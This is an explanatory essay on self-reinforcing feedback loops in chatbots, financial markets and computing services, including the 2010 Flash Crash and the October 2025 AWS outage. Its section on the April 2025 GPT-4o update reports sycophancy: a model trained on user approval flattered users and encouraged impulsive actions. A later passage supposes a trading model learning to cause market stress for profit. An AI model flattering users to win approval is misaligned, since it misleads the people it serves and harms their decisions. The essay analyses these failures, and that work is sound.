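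Their data from real users come from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on a separate website. The researchers grouped the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. They checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched to a newer version. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data.

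Other tests gave less clear results. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When heavy users were followed individually, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. People may also ask a new version about different things because it is better at some tasks. Most importantly, the study did not trace any belief from a chatbot to its users and into a later model. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it is best treated as a reason to run a proper experiment, which AI companies could do most easily.

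Laboratory experiments provide firmer evidence about individual steps. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems amplified human biases, and people who interacted with these systems became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people. According to The Debrief, participants were less influenced when told that the AI's answers came from another person, which suggests that the influence depended partly on their expecting AI to be more accurate. Accurate AI systems improved people's judgements, so trust in AI can also spread corrections.

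Qiu and colleagues object that laboratory studies of this kind use artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. Real conversations with a chatbot are longer and more personal, which could make the effect weaker or stronger. Dohnány and colleagues argue that in long conversations a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's cognitive biases can reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs and deepening isolation. They say this may bring on or maintain symptoms of psychiatric illness in extreme cases. This loop runs inside a single conversation or relationship, so it could seriously harm individuals without spreading through society or reaching a training dataset.

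### Less effort and less shared knowledge

A chatbot could also damage public knowledge by giving correct answers. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon fixing an obscure fault and posts the solution on a forum, where other programmers and future AI models learn from it. If a chatbot fixes the fault in a minute, she saves an afternoon but posts nothing. Economists call the resulting decline in shared knowledge "knowledge collapse".

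*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses a prominent model of this process, in which AI replaces human effort but not the general knowledge that the effort used to produce. People and AI systems both depend on that knowledge, so both eventually become less reliable. This conclusion depends on how sharply people cut their own effort as AI improves, which the model assumes rather than measures. Little is lost if programmers merely stop posting trivial fixes, but the loss could be severe if they stop investigating faults altogether. The model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is also increasingly hard to defend, according to the paper.

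The model's remedy is to make AI deliberately less precise, so that people keep thinking for themselves. The appraisal calls this politically and commercially unrealistic in most cases and favours investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes another recent model, in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI system that becomes less useful as more people rely on it. Overall welfare can end up lower than before AI existed. But if the AI system becomes less useful, people have a reason to make more effort again, which should slow the decline. Whether this would happen soon enough is unknown, and knowledge collapse remains a theoretical result.

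### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that shows how training on users' approval can go wrong in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

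Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations had good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor safeguard because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem, so a more flattering model was likely to do well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, which it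 later called the wrong decision.

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version back before paying users did.

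ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how many people acted on bad advice, so the total harm is unknown. The company had kept the previous version of the model, so it could switch back quickly, but this would not undo any decisions users had made in the meantime.

The episode is the clearest example here of feedback causing trouble in a deployed system, but the loop ran only once. Users' approval changed the model, and OpenAI withdrew it before reactions to the flattering version could train another, so nobody knows whether the flattery would have grown with each round or levelled off as users tired of it. The speed of the reversal may also be misleading, because the change was sudden and easy to notice. If the same signal had made each update only slightly more agreeable than the last, every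 version might have passed its tests and pleased its users, and the problem might not have become obvious at any particular moment.

As with Facebook's ranking, nobody appears to have wanted the result, but one company owned the whole loop, which made the reversal possible. If false beliefs had spread among users and into other companies' training data, no single firm could have restored an earlier version.

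## Trading programs that react to each other's trades

In a financial market, no single firm controls the feedback loop, which can run in thousandths of a second. Each trade sets a price, and traders and their programs use that price to decide on the next trade. Usually their reactions limit price changes, because a lower price attracts buyers. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics says systemic risk arises when these reactions stop cancelling out, so that one trader's distress causes distress among others.

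This can happen through forced selling. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when the shares lose value, and a stop-loss order triggers an automatic sale once the price falls to a set level. It can also happen when buyers withdraw. Much of the buying in a modern market comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and earn a little on each trade. They may stop bidding when prices move too fast to judge the risk.

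Suppose selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by one point, and each one-point fall makes other traders sell 500 more, after subtracting purchases by bargain hunters. Each round of selling is half the size of the last, a gain of 0.5, so the original sale eventually lowers the price by two points. If half the buyers then leave, selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by two points immediately. Each round of selling now triggers another of the same size, so the gain is 1 and the price keeps falling, even though the sellers' rules have not changed.

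### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case began on May 6, 2010, in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading, published a joint account that September, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. If a sale's effect on the price is inversely proportional to these offers, the gain had already more than doubled.

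At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group, which Reuters later named as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

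The 9% rule created a loop of its own, since the program's sales led to more trading, which made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop. The loop's strength depended on how often other traders resold the contracts. If nobody had resold them, selling 100 contracts would have added 100 to the volume and made the program sell nine more a minute later, a gain of 0.09. The gain would have reached 1 if each contract the program sold had led to about 11 contracts of trading in total.

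Much of that reselling came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. The SEC and CFTC describe what followed:

- From 2:41 to 2:44 p.m., the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 contracts they had accumulated. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, and the price fell about 3%.
- From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly by passing them back and forth, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.
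- At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
- At 2:45:33, trading resumed, the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.
- At about 2:51, the fund's program finished selling.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while prices were rising rapidly. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, and the lack of buyers mattered at least as much. Other investors were also selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

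High-frequency traders and slower market makers absorbed only a small part of the gap of 30,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used confidential records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade. It classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. Adding the slower market makers, the total never exceeded 6,000. Most of the rest went to traders who could buy futures while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

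The high-frequency traders behaved as usual during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings was the same as on the previous three days. In a 2014 version of the paper, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at each price before slower traders could. On a calm day this makes the price move slightly sooner, but on 6 May it used up offers to buy just as they were running out.

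A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many market makers' programs had paused automatically because of the sharp moves, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were errors or reflected a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many reduced their bids or left the market. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids as low as a penny, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Most of the absurd prices came after the pause in futures trading, which had not brought buyers back to these shares.

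The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) puts the sell-off at $1 trillion, but most of that value had returned by about 3 p.m., and the main indices closed about 3% down. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Someone whose stop-loss order had sold a share at half its earlier price fell short of that threshold and kept the loss, and such permanent losses measure the harm better than the $1 trillion figure.

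An earlier crash, on 19 October 1987, did more lasting damage. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6% that day and took more than a year to recover. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fall, which is self-reinforcing by design. How much of the fall it caused is disputed, because markets with little portfolio insurance also crashed. The American economy still grew the following year.

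### Navinder Sarao and the trigger

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to Fortune (2015), this was the first time American regulators had alleged that manipulation contributed to the Flash Crash. CFTC (2015) accused him of creating artificial E-mini prices on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

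Sarao used a "layering" program that typically placed about 2,400 contracts for sale at prices a few steps above the best offer. Nobody was likely to buy at those prices, but the orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell, and he could profit if others reacted. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). The proposed settlement required him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading for life (FindKnowDo, *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*). In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in jail and helped the government find other cheats.

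Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea did not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined records of E-mini orders to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. Using 34 days from 2010 and 2011, it measured how an extra 2,400 contracts for sale at Sarao's usual distance from the best price affected the price over the next five seconds. The effect was at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The price fell about 500 basis points in the crash, around 37,000 times as much.

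That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an average over 34 mostly ordinary days may understate the effect in a market that has almost run out of buyers, where the gain is higher. Aldrich and colleagues also concede that some programs might have watched for large orders far from the best price and left the market because of them. Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, found that order imbalances of this kind affected prices. But the market had looked similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without crashing, so Sarao's orders were not enough on their own to cause the crash.

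The Flash Crash does not meet the strictest definition of "no attacker", because a manipulator, Sarao, was active that day. It still fits the main reading of "without agents", because Sarao meant to move prices slightly for profit, and there is no good evidence that he or anyone else wanted the market to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues argue that he could not have foreseen the collapse.

The Systemic Risk Centre argues that researchers should study the amplifying mechanisms more than the triggers, because there are fewer of them. This seems right about Sarao, but it understates Waddell & Reed's responsibility. If the fund had sold over five hours, as it had before, the market might well have absorbed the sale. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit", which is fair as long as it does not mean that nobody could have prevented the crash.

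### Measuring how much trading triggers more trading

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure the loop by fitting a Hawkes process to changes in the E-mini price from 1998 to 2010. They estimated that the branching ratio, which is the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones, rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. This implies that the average cluster, made up of an initial price change and all the changes that followed from it, grew from about 1.4 changes to more than 3.3. The result fits the popular idea that automated trading has made markets more unstable.

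Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. In their view, markets have always been near the critical point, and automation has only made the reactions faster. The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how long a price change keeps triggering others. Filimonov and Sornette fitted short stretches of data and assumed that the influence fades quickly, while Hardiman and colleagues let it fade over as much as several days, so that many small late effects add up to a higher ratio.

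The slow version can count reactions to outside news as feedback if its model assumes a constant background rate, as described earlier. Filimonov and Sornette showed in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that shifts in the background rate can produce an estimate near 1 even when the true ratio is zero. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) later let the background rate vary and firmly rejected the claim that the markets they studied were critical.

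The near-critical figure is probably too high for this reason, but the earlier figure may be too low, because fitting short stretches of data leaves out any influence that lasts for hours. Estimates from about 0.7 to nearly 1 imply multipliers from 3 to 100 or more, so we can't tell much from them about how close a market is to runaway trading.

Even a precise branching ratio would not measure the danger of a crash, because these models count price changes without regard to their direction. If the price keeps bouncing between two neighbouring values because programs react to each other, the branching ratio may be very high even though the price has not moved overall. A crash requires reactions that push the price in the same direction. The rapid loss of buyers on 6 May would also not necessarily appear in a branching ratio estimated from earlier data.

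### Many firms with similar AI models

The programs in 2010 followed fairly simple rules. A newer concern is that many firms may use AI models that resemble each other, because they come from the same few suppliers or learned from the same data, and will therefore make the same mistakes at the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, built a mathematical model of this, which they released as a preprint in April. They write the strength of the loop as

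r = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how similar their errors are, β is how strongly a wrong price changes the true value of the asset, and λ′ is how far trades move the price. Losses in rare crashes are then multiplied by 1/(1−r), the same multiplier as in the recommended song.

The term β represents the effect of share prices on companies' real value. If AI models wrongly mark down a company, its share price falls, lenders charge it more, and the company really does become less valuable. When the models are retrained on the new data, the original markdown looks correct. In the model, errors are amplified only when this feedback is present and the AI systems are similar. With β at zero, similar errors make prices more volatile, but r is zero. When ρ is zero, r is also zero because independent errors largely cancel.

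That conclusion applies to this particular kind of feedback. In the Flash Crash, forced selling and disappearing bids amplified a sale without changing the value of any company, and the formula leaves out both. Meng and Chen acknowledge that debt and other mechanisms can amplify losses in different models. A regulator who read their result as a general rule might wrongly conclude that identical trading programs are harmless wherever prices don't affect the real economy.

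Meng and Chen estimate that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28, using data on the holdings of 10,957 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in rare crashes 18% to 54% larger. This is well short of runaway growth, but the inputs are uncertain. The figure for φ is based on how much portfolios have converged, which could also happen because more people copy an index. Meng and Chen say that their estimate of β does not establish cause and effect.

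They also claim that the risk accelerates as more investors adopt AI, because λ′ falls and the market loses depth. But they define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower value should mean a deeper market, in which each trade moves the price less. The claim of acceleration is unreliable unless there is a better argument for this step. The idea that AI could cause hysteresis is more plausible. If analysts lose their skills while AI does their work, a firm that switches the AI off will not immediately regain its independent judgement.

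Regulators share these worries but have little more evidence. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Such a crash would have a deliberate actor, because the model would be causing the instability in order to profit. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data. Neither body identified a past crash caused by similar AI models.

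One possible example that Meng and Chen mention is the 12.4% one-day fall in Japan's Nikkei share index in August 2024. But many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen and had to sell when the yen rose, and ordinary forced selling like this can happen without AI. Their other example, a 67% jump in the share price of the ride-hailing company Lyft after a typing error in its results, better illustrates programs reacting alike to one bad input. The jump was brief because the company corrected the error.

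### What a trading halt can and cannot stop

The five-second pause in 2010 is the most famous success of a trading halt. The exchange's system triggered it because a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, regardless of how far the market had already fallen. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. An auction then set a new price. This gave buyers time to return and gathered their bids in one place. In terms of the earlier example, the pause lowered the gain by restoring depth, without requiring anyone to stop selling.

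CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the rally. The timing fits, but Aldrich and colleagues offer another possible explanation. During the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started right after. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and a single event is not enough to confirm or rule it out. They also found that the usual link between futures prices and share orders on Nasdaq broke down after the pause and did not return until about 2:55.

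In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short trading pauses followed by auctions. The SEC had already announced halts for individual shares in 2010, after a preliminary report on that May's crash. Halts can also make it harder to correct prices. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who would normally have corrected a fund's price found it hard to do so because of repeated halts in the fund or in some of the shares it held.

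An expected halt can also bring selling forward, because traders who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before the price reaches the threshold. Their sales push the price closer to it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a halt at a known price makes the market more volatile and more likely to reach that price.

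China, for example, introduced a rule in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit both limits. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night, citing the magnet effect. Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, so nobody knows how far they would have dropped without the rule. But the second limit was only two percentage points below the first, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had an obvious reason to sell quickly.

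American exchanges set their limits further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the market hit the first limit on four days, halting trading each time, but never reached the second. There was no rush to the next limit like the one in China, though this does not prove that the halts worked. The pause in 2010 was even harder to anticipate because it depended on the state of the order book, not on a published percentage fall.

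Halts work best when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily absent, as on 6 May 2010. If investors must sell to repay debts, they will still have to sell when trading resumes, and a halt may only give them time to sell something else.

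## Computing services that keep themselves overloaded

Websites, payment systems and phone apps depend on servers, computers that answer requests from other programs. When an answer takes too long, the requesting program usually sends the request again. This helps if the first request got lost, but if the server is slow because it is overloaded, the repeated request adds to its load. The overload can then outlast whatever started it, without anyone making a choice at any step. Of the loops covered here, these come closest to the strictest reading of "without agents".

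*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) gave such breakdowns a common name and framework. A service begins in a vulnerable state, in which it works normally but has too little spare capacity to absorb the extra work a feedback loop could create. A trigger, such as a burst of visitors or a faulty update, overloads the service, and the loop then keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because problems of this kind were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

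### How retries trap a service

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700. If a user's program gets no answer within a second, it sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. Normally, nearly every first attempt succeeds, so the load stays at about 700.

Now half of the machines lose power for a few minutes, which cuts capacity to 500 requests a second. Requests arrive faster than the service can answer them, and a queue forms. Within about three seconds the wait exceeds one second, so every answer arrives too late. Every program now makes all three attempts, and the load climbs to 2,100 requests a second. When the power returns, capacity goes back to 1,000, but answers still arrive too late because the load is still 2,100.

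The service recovers only if demand falls below about 333 requests a second, because three attempts at each request then add up to about 1,000 attempts a second, the most it can handle. Before the power cut, it could safely handle demand of 700 requests a second. This is hysteresis, as in the forum that stayed quiet after its regulars came back.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that an overloaded service answers nothing in time. If the service still answered 1,000 attempts a second in time, it would recover by itself at any demand below 1,000, because senders stop retrying once they get an answer. The service in the example stays overloaded because it works through a queue of old requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Real services fall somewhere between these extremes.

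*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule that a service always recovers once the trigger ends if demand is below a threshold, which is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load. In the example, the threshold is 333. Above it, the outcome depends on the size of the trigger and how long it lasts. At a demand of 700, the load can grow by a factor of 1.43 before it exceeds the normal capacity, so the service recovers if engineers fix the trigger before retries have multiplied the load that much. At 900, the factor is only 1.11, so engineers have much less time.

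A loop can also reduce capacity instead of adding load. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, deals with 90% of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests reach the database, which is then too slow to supply the answers that would refill the cache.

They also report a case from inside Twitter. Programs regularly clear memory they no longer need, which takes processing time. As queues grew, there was more memory to clear, which slowed the service and made the queues grow further. A load test on a busy day started this cycle. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the share of successful requests stayed below its target for many minutes, until the service restarted.

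### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, data transfer between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes how Jacobson and Mike Karels traced the cause to the rules for sending data. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* reports that mail that used to arrive in minutes took a day. It gives the reduced speed as 320 bits a second, exactly eight times Jacobson's figure, and the discrepancy probably comes from confusing bits with bytes.

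Computers on the internet send data in packets. The receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. The standard rule set the waiting time at about twice the average round trip. Jacobson found that this rule worked only for loads up to 30% of capacity. Above that, delays varied so much that senders resent packets that were still on their way. In one of his test connections, useful data took up only 35% of the available capacity, and the sender transmitted some of it five times.

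John Nagle had already named this condition "congestion collapse" in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984). He reported that it was stable. When his group deliberately pushed a network into it, the network stayed there.

Jacobson modelled the queue as L(i) = N + γ·L(i−1), where N is new traffic and γ covers the traffic left over from the previous interval and the repeats it causes. This is the formula for the recommended song, with γ as the gain. When γ is above 1 the queue grows exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast as it grows. The new rules made them do this:

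- Measure how much the round-trip time varies, and wait longer for an acknowledgement when it varies a lot.
- Wait exponentially longer before each further repeat of the same packet.
- Start with a single packet in transit, and add one for each acknowledgement.
- Halve the amount of data in transit whenever an acknowledgement fails to arrive in time, then increase it by about one packet per round trip.

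Computers now responded to a missing acknowledgement by sending less data instead of more, which turned a loop that had worsened congestion into one that reduced it. In a repeat of the test connection, starting slowly raised the useful speed from 7 to 16 kilobytes a second. By 2000, the internet's standards required these rules, and Floyd credited them in *Congestion Control Principles* (2000) with preventing further congestion collapse.

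The fix worked without central control of the network, but the computers at the network's edges had to adopt it. It also covers only how those computers send packets. Whether an app repeats a whole request after a timeout depends on a separate rule, which its developers may have written without similar restraint.

### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues found 21 incidents that looked like metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports. The Twitter case brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Spotify. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes and hidden bugs, triggered about 45% of the public cases, and surges in load triggered about 35%. About 45% of the public cases had more than one trigger. Retries were by far the most common sustaining loop, present in 11 of the 21.

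The longest outage, at IBM, lasted more than three days, and the most common length was between four and ten hours. The shortest, about ten minutes, affected a database cluster running at only 10% to 30% of its capacity. The cluster recovered by itself once the trigger was gone, so this was not strictly a metastable failure, but it illustrates the stable state well.

These percentages are rough because the reports varied in detail and the researchers had to judge which failures had sustained themselves. Companies also tend to publish reports only on serious incidents, so the survey cannot show how often services get into this state and escape it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes such failures as rare, since engineers' usual precautions deal with most faults. They are more common among the worst outages. Huang and colleagues attribute at least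 4 of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade to them.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. Most of the outage came after engineers had repaired the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what happened.

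The original fault was in the naming records that programs use to find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of an updating program maintain these records. One copy ran unusually late and overwrote a new record with an old version, which another copy then deleted because it was out of date. This left the record empty, and programs could no longer find the database. The automatic system could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

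The fault then spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, because EC2 relied on DynamoDB. A management program keeps what AWS calls a lease on each physical machine that hosts these servers by checking on it every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases began to expire. Virtual servers that were already running continued as normal, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

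When the database came back, the management program tried to renew a huge number of leases. This took so long that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it had no established procedure for getting out of it. The main events, in Pacific time, were:

- At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, the naming record became empty.
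- At 2:25 a.m., engineers finished restoring the record, and customers could reach the database again within 15 minutes.
- At 4:14 a.m., after several other measures, engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues.
- At 5:28 a.m., all the leases were back, but a backlog of network settings kept many new virtual servers from connecting.
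- At 10:36 a.m., engineers had cleared that backlog.
- At 1:50 p.m., EC2 was working normally, and most of the remaining services recovered by 2:20 p.m.

The lease problem closely fits the definition of a metastable failure. The trigger was gone by 2:25, but the loop blocked recovery until engineers intervened almost two hours later. No step in the loop required a human decision, and people acted only to curb it.

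It is less clear whether the overload sustained itself during the roughly nine hours after 5:28, since an ordinary backlog can also take hours to clear. But another loop did occur in this period. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so they sometimes marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. The results kept switching between healthy and faulty, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped this loop at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal.

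Outside AWS, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). People who rang organisations that use AWS's call-centre software heard busy tones, error messages or silence. An earlier AWS outage in December 2021, which Huang and colleagues classify as metastable, disrupted airlines and payment systems for several hours. These are serious nuisances, and a call that fails to connect could occasionally lead to a death, but none of these accounts reports one.

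### Why the CrowdStrike failure was different

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The crashes disrupted ordinary life more than the AWS outage did, but they did not form a self-reinforcing loop. Each computer crashed because it had received the same faulty file, and its crash did not make other computers more likely to crash.

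The failure was still systemic for an airline or a hospital, because it spread from the computers to everything that relied on them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, which protected computers that had not yet installed it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand, so recovery took days even without a feedback loop.

Limits on retries would not have helped here, but sending the update to 1% of customers first would probably have confined the damage to about 85,000 computers. Staged releases also help against metastable failures triggered by a faulty update, but not those triggered by a surge in demand.

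### Getting a stuck service working again

Once a loop sustains the overload, fixing the trigger is not enough to end it. Engineers then usually refuse some requests so the service can answer the rest in time, which is called load shedding. They did this in more than half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied.

In the retry example, suppose engineers turn away 400 of the 700 requests each second, which uses almost none of the service's capacity. The remaining 300 produce at most 900 attempts, which the service can handle. Once it has cleared the old queue, first attempts succeed again, the load falls to 300 attempts per second, and the engineers can gradually accept the other requests again. Turning away only half would fail, because the remaining 350 requests would produce 1,050 attempts, more than the service can handle. Huang and colleagues say that engineers who don't understand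 the loop cannot easily tell how much load to shed, which prolongs outages. Adding capacity can also work, but the service in this example would need more than twice as much.

Operators can weaken the loop in advance by limiting retries. If each request is allowed two attempts instead of three, the service recovers at any demand below 500, whereas with unlimited attempts no level of demand is safe. A limit on total retries works better still. If retries can never exceed 10% of new requests, a demand of 700 produces a load of at most 770, and the service recovers without help. Longer waiting times also delay the start of the loop, but users then wait longer when a request has actually been lost.

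Restarting machines clears out old requests, as it did at AWS, but restarting them all together can immediately bring back the overload, because the caches may be empty and everyone who has been waiting may arrive at once. In the database example, engineers would have to admit no more than 300 requests a second until the cache had refilled. A staged restart avoids a sudden surge by bringing back a few machines or users at a time.

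After the October outage, AWS said it would automatically limit incoming work based on queue length and test how the lease system recovers. The limit is probably the more valuable change, because it can act within seconds, while the engineers needed almost two hours to find something that worked. But it protects only the system that has it, so engineers still have to find the other loops. Isaacs and colleagues propose using mathematical models and simulations to find them before a service fails.

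### Why services drift back towards danger

The service in the example would be safe from every trigger only if it never used more than a third of its capacity. Charapko (2024), whose own example has a load of 750 and a capacity of 1,000, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that so much spare capacity is wasteful and expensive. He would accept the vulnerable state and focus on protecting the weakest components and making triggers less likely to cause an overload. This is surely right for a music service, but an emergency phone line may well justify the money spent on spare machines.

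Retries are tempting for a similar reason, since engineers see the benefit every day but may not see the harm for years. Brooker points out that retries improve a service's everyday error rate while making it more vulnerable to collapse. If 1% of attempts fail independently, allowing three attempts reduces failures to one request in a million. During an overload, failures are not independent because one long queue delays every attempt, so the same rule triples the load.

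A service can also become vulnerable without anyone changing it. If demand in the example grows from 300 to 400 requests a second over a year, it passes the limit of 333, but the service's response time and error rate stay the same.

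## How information loops reach bank runs, mob violence and missile alerts

A retry loop first harms the machines that run it, but an alarming message does damage only when someone acts on it, for instance by emptying a bank account, joining a crowd or putting bombers on alert. These acts create a feedback loop only if they produce more alarming messages.

The gain of such a loop is the number of people who hear an alarming message because of one act, multiplied by the fraction of them who then act. If one withdrawal alerts ten other customers and 5% of them withdraw too, the gain is 0.5. A rumour that reaches millions of people has a gain of zero if none of them act.

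### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Banks lend or invest most of the money their customers deposit, so no bank can repay everyone at once. A customer who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. In the United States, deposit insurance covers the first $250,000 per customer at each bank, which removes that reason for most households.

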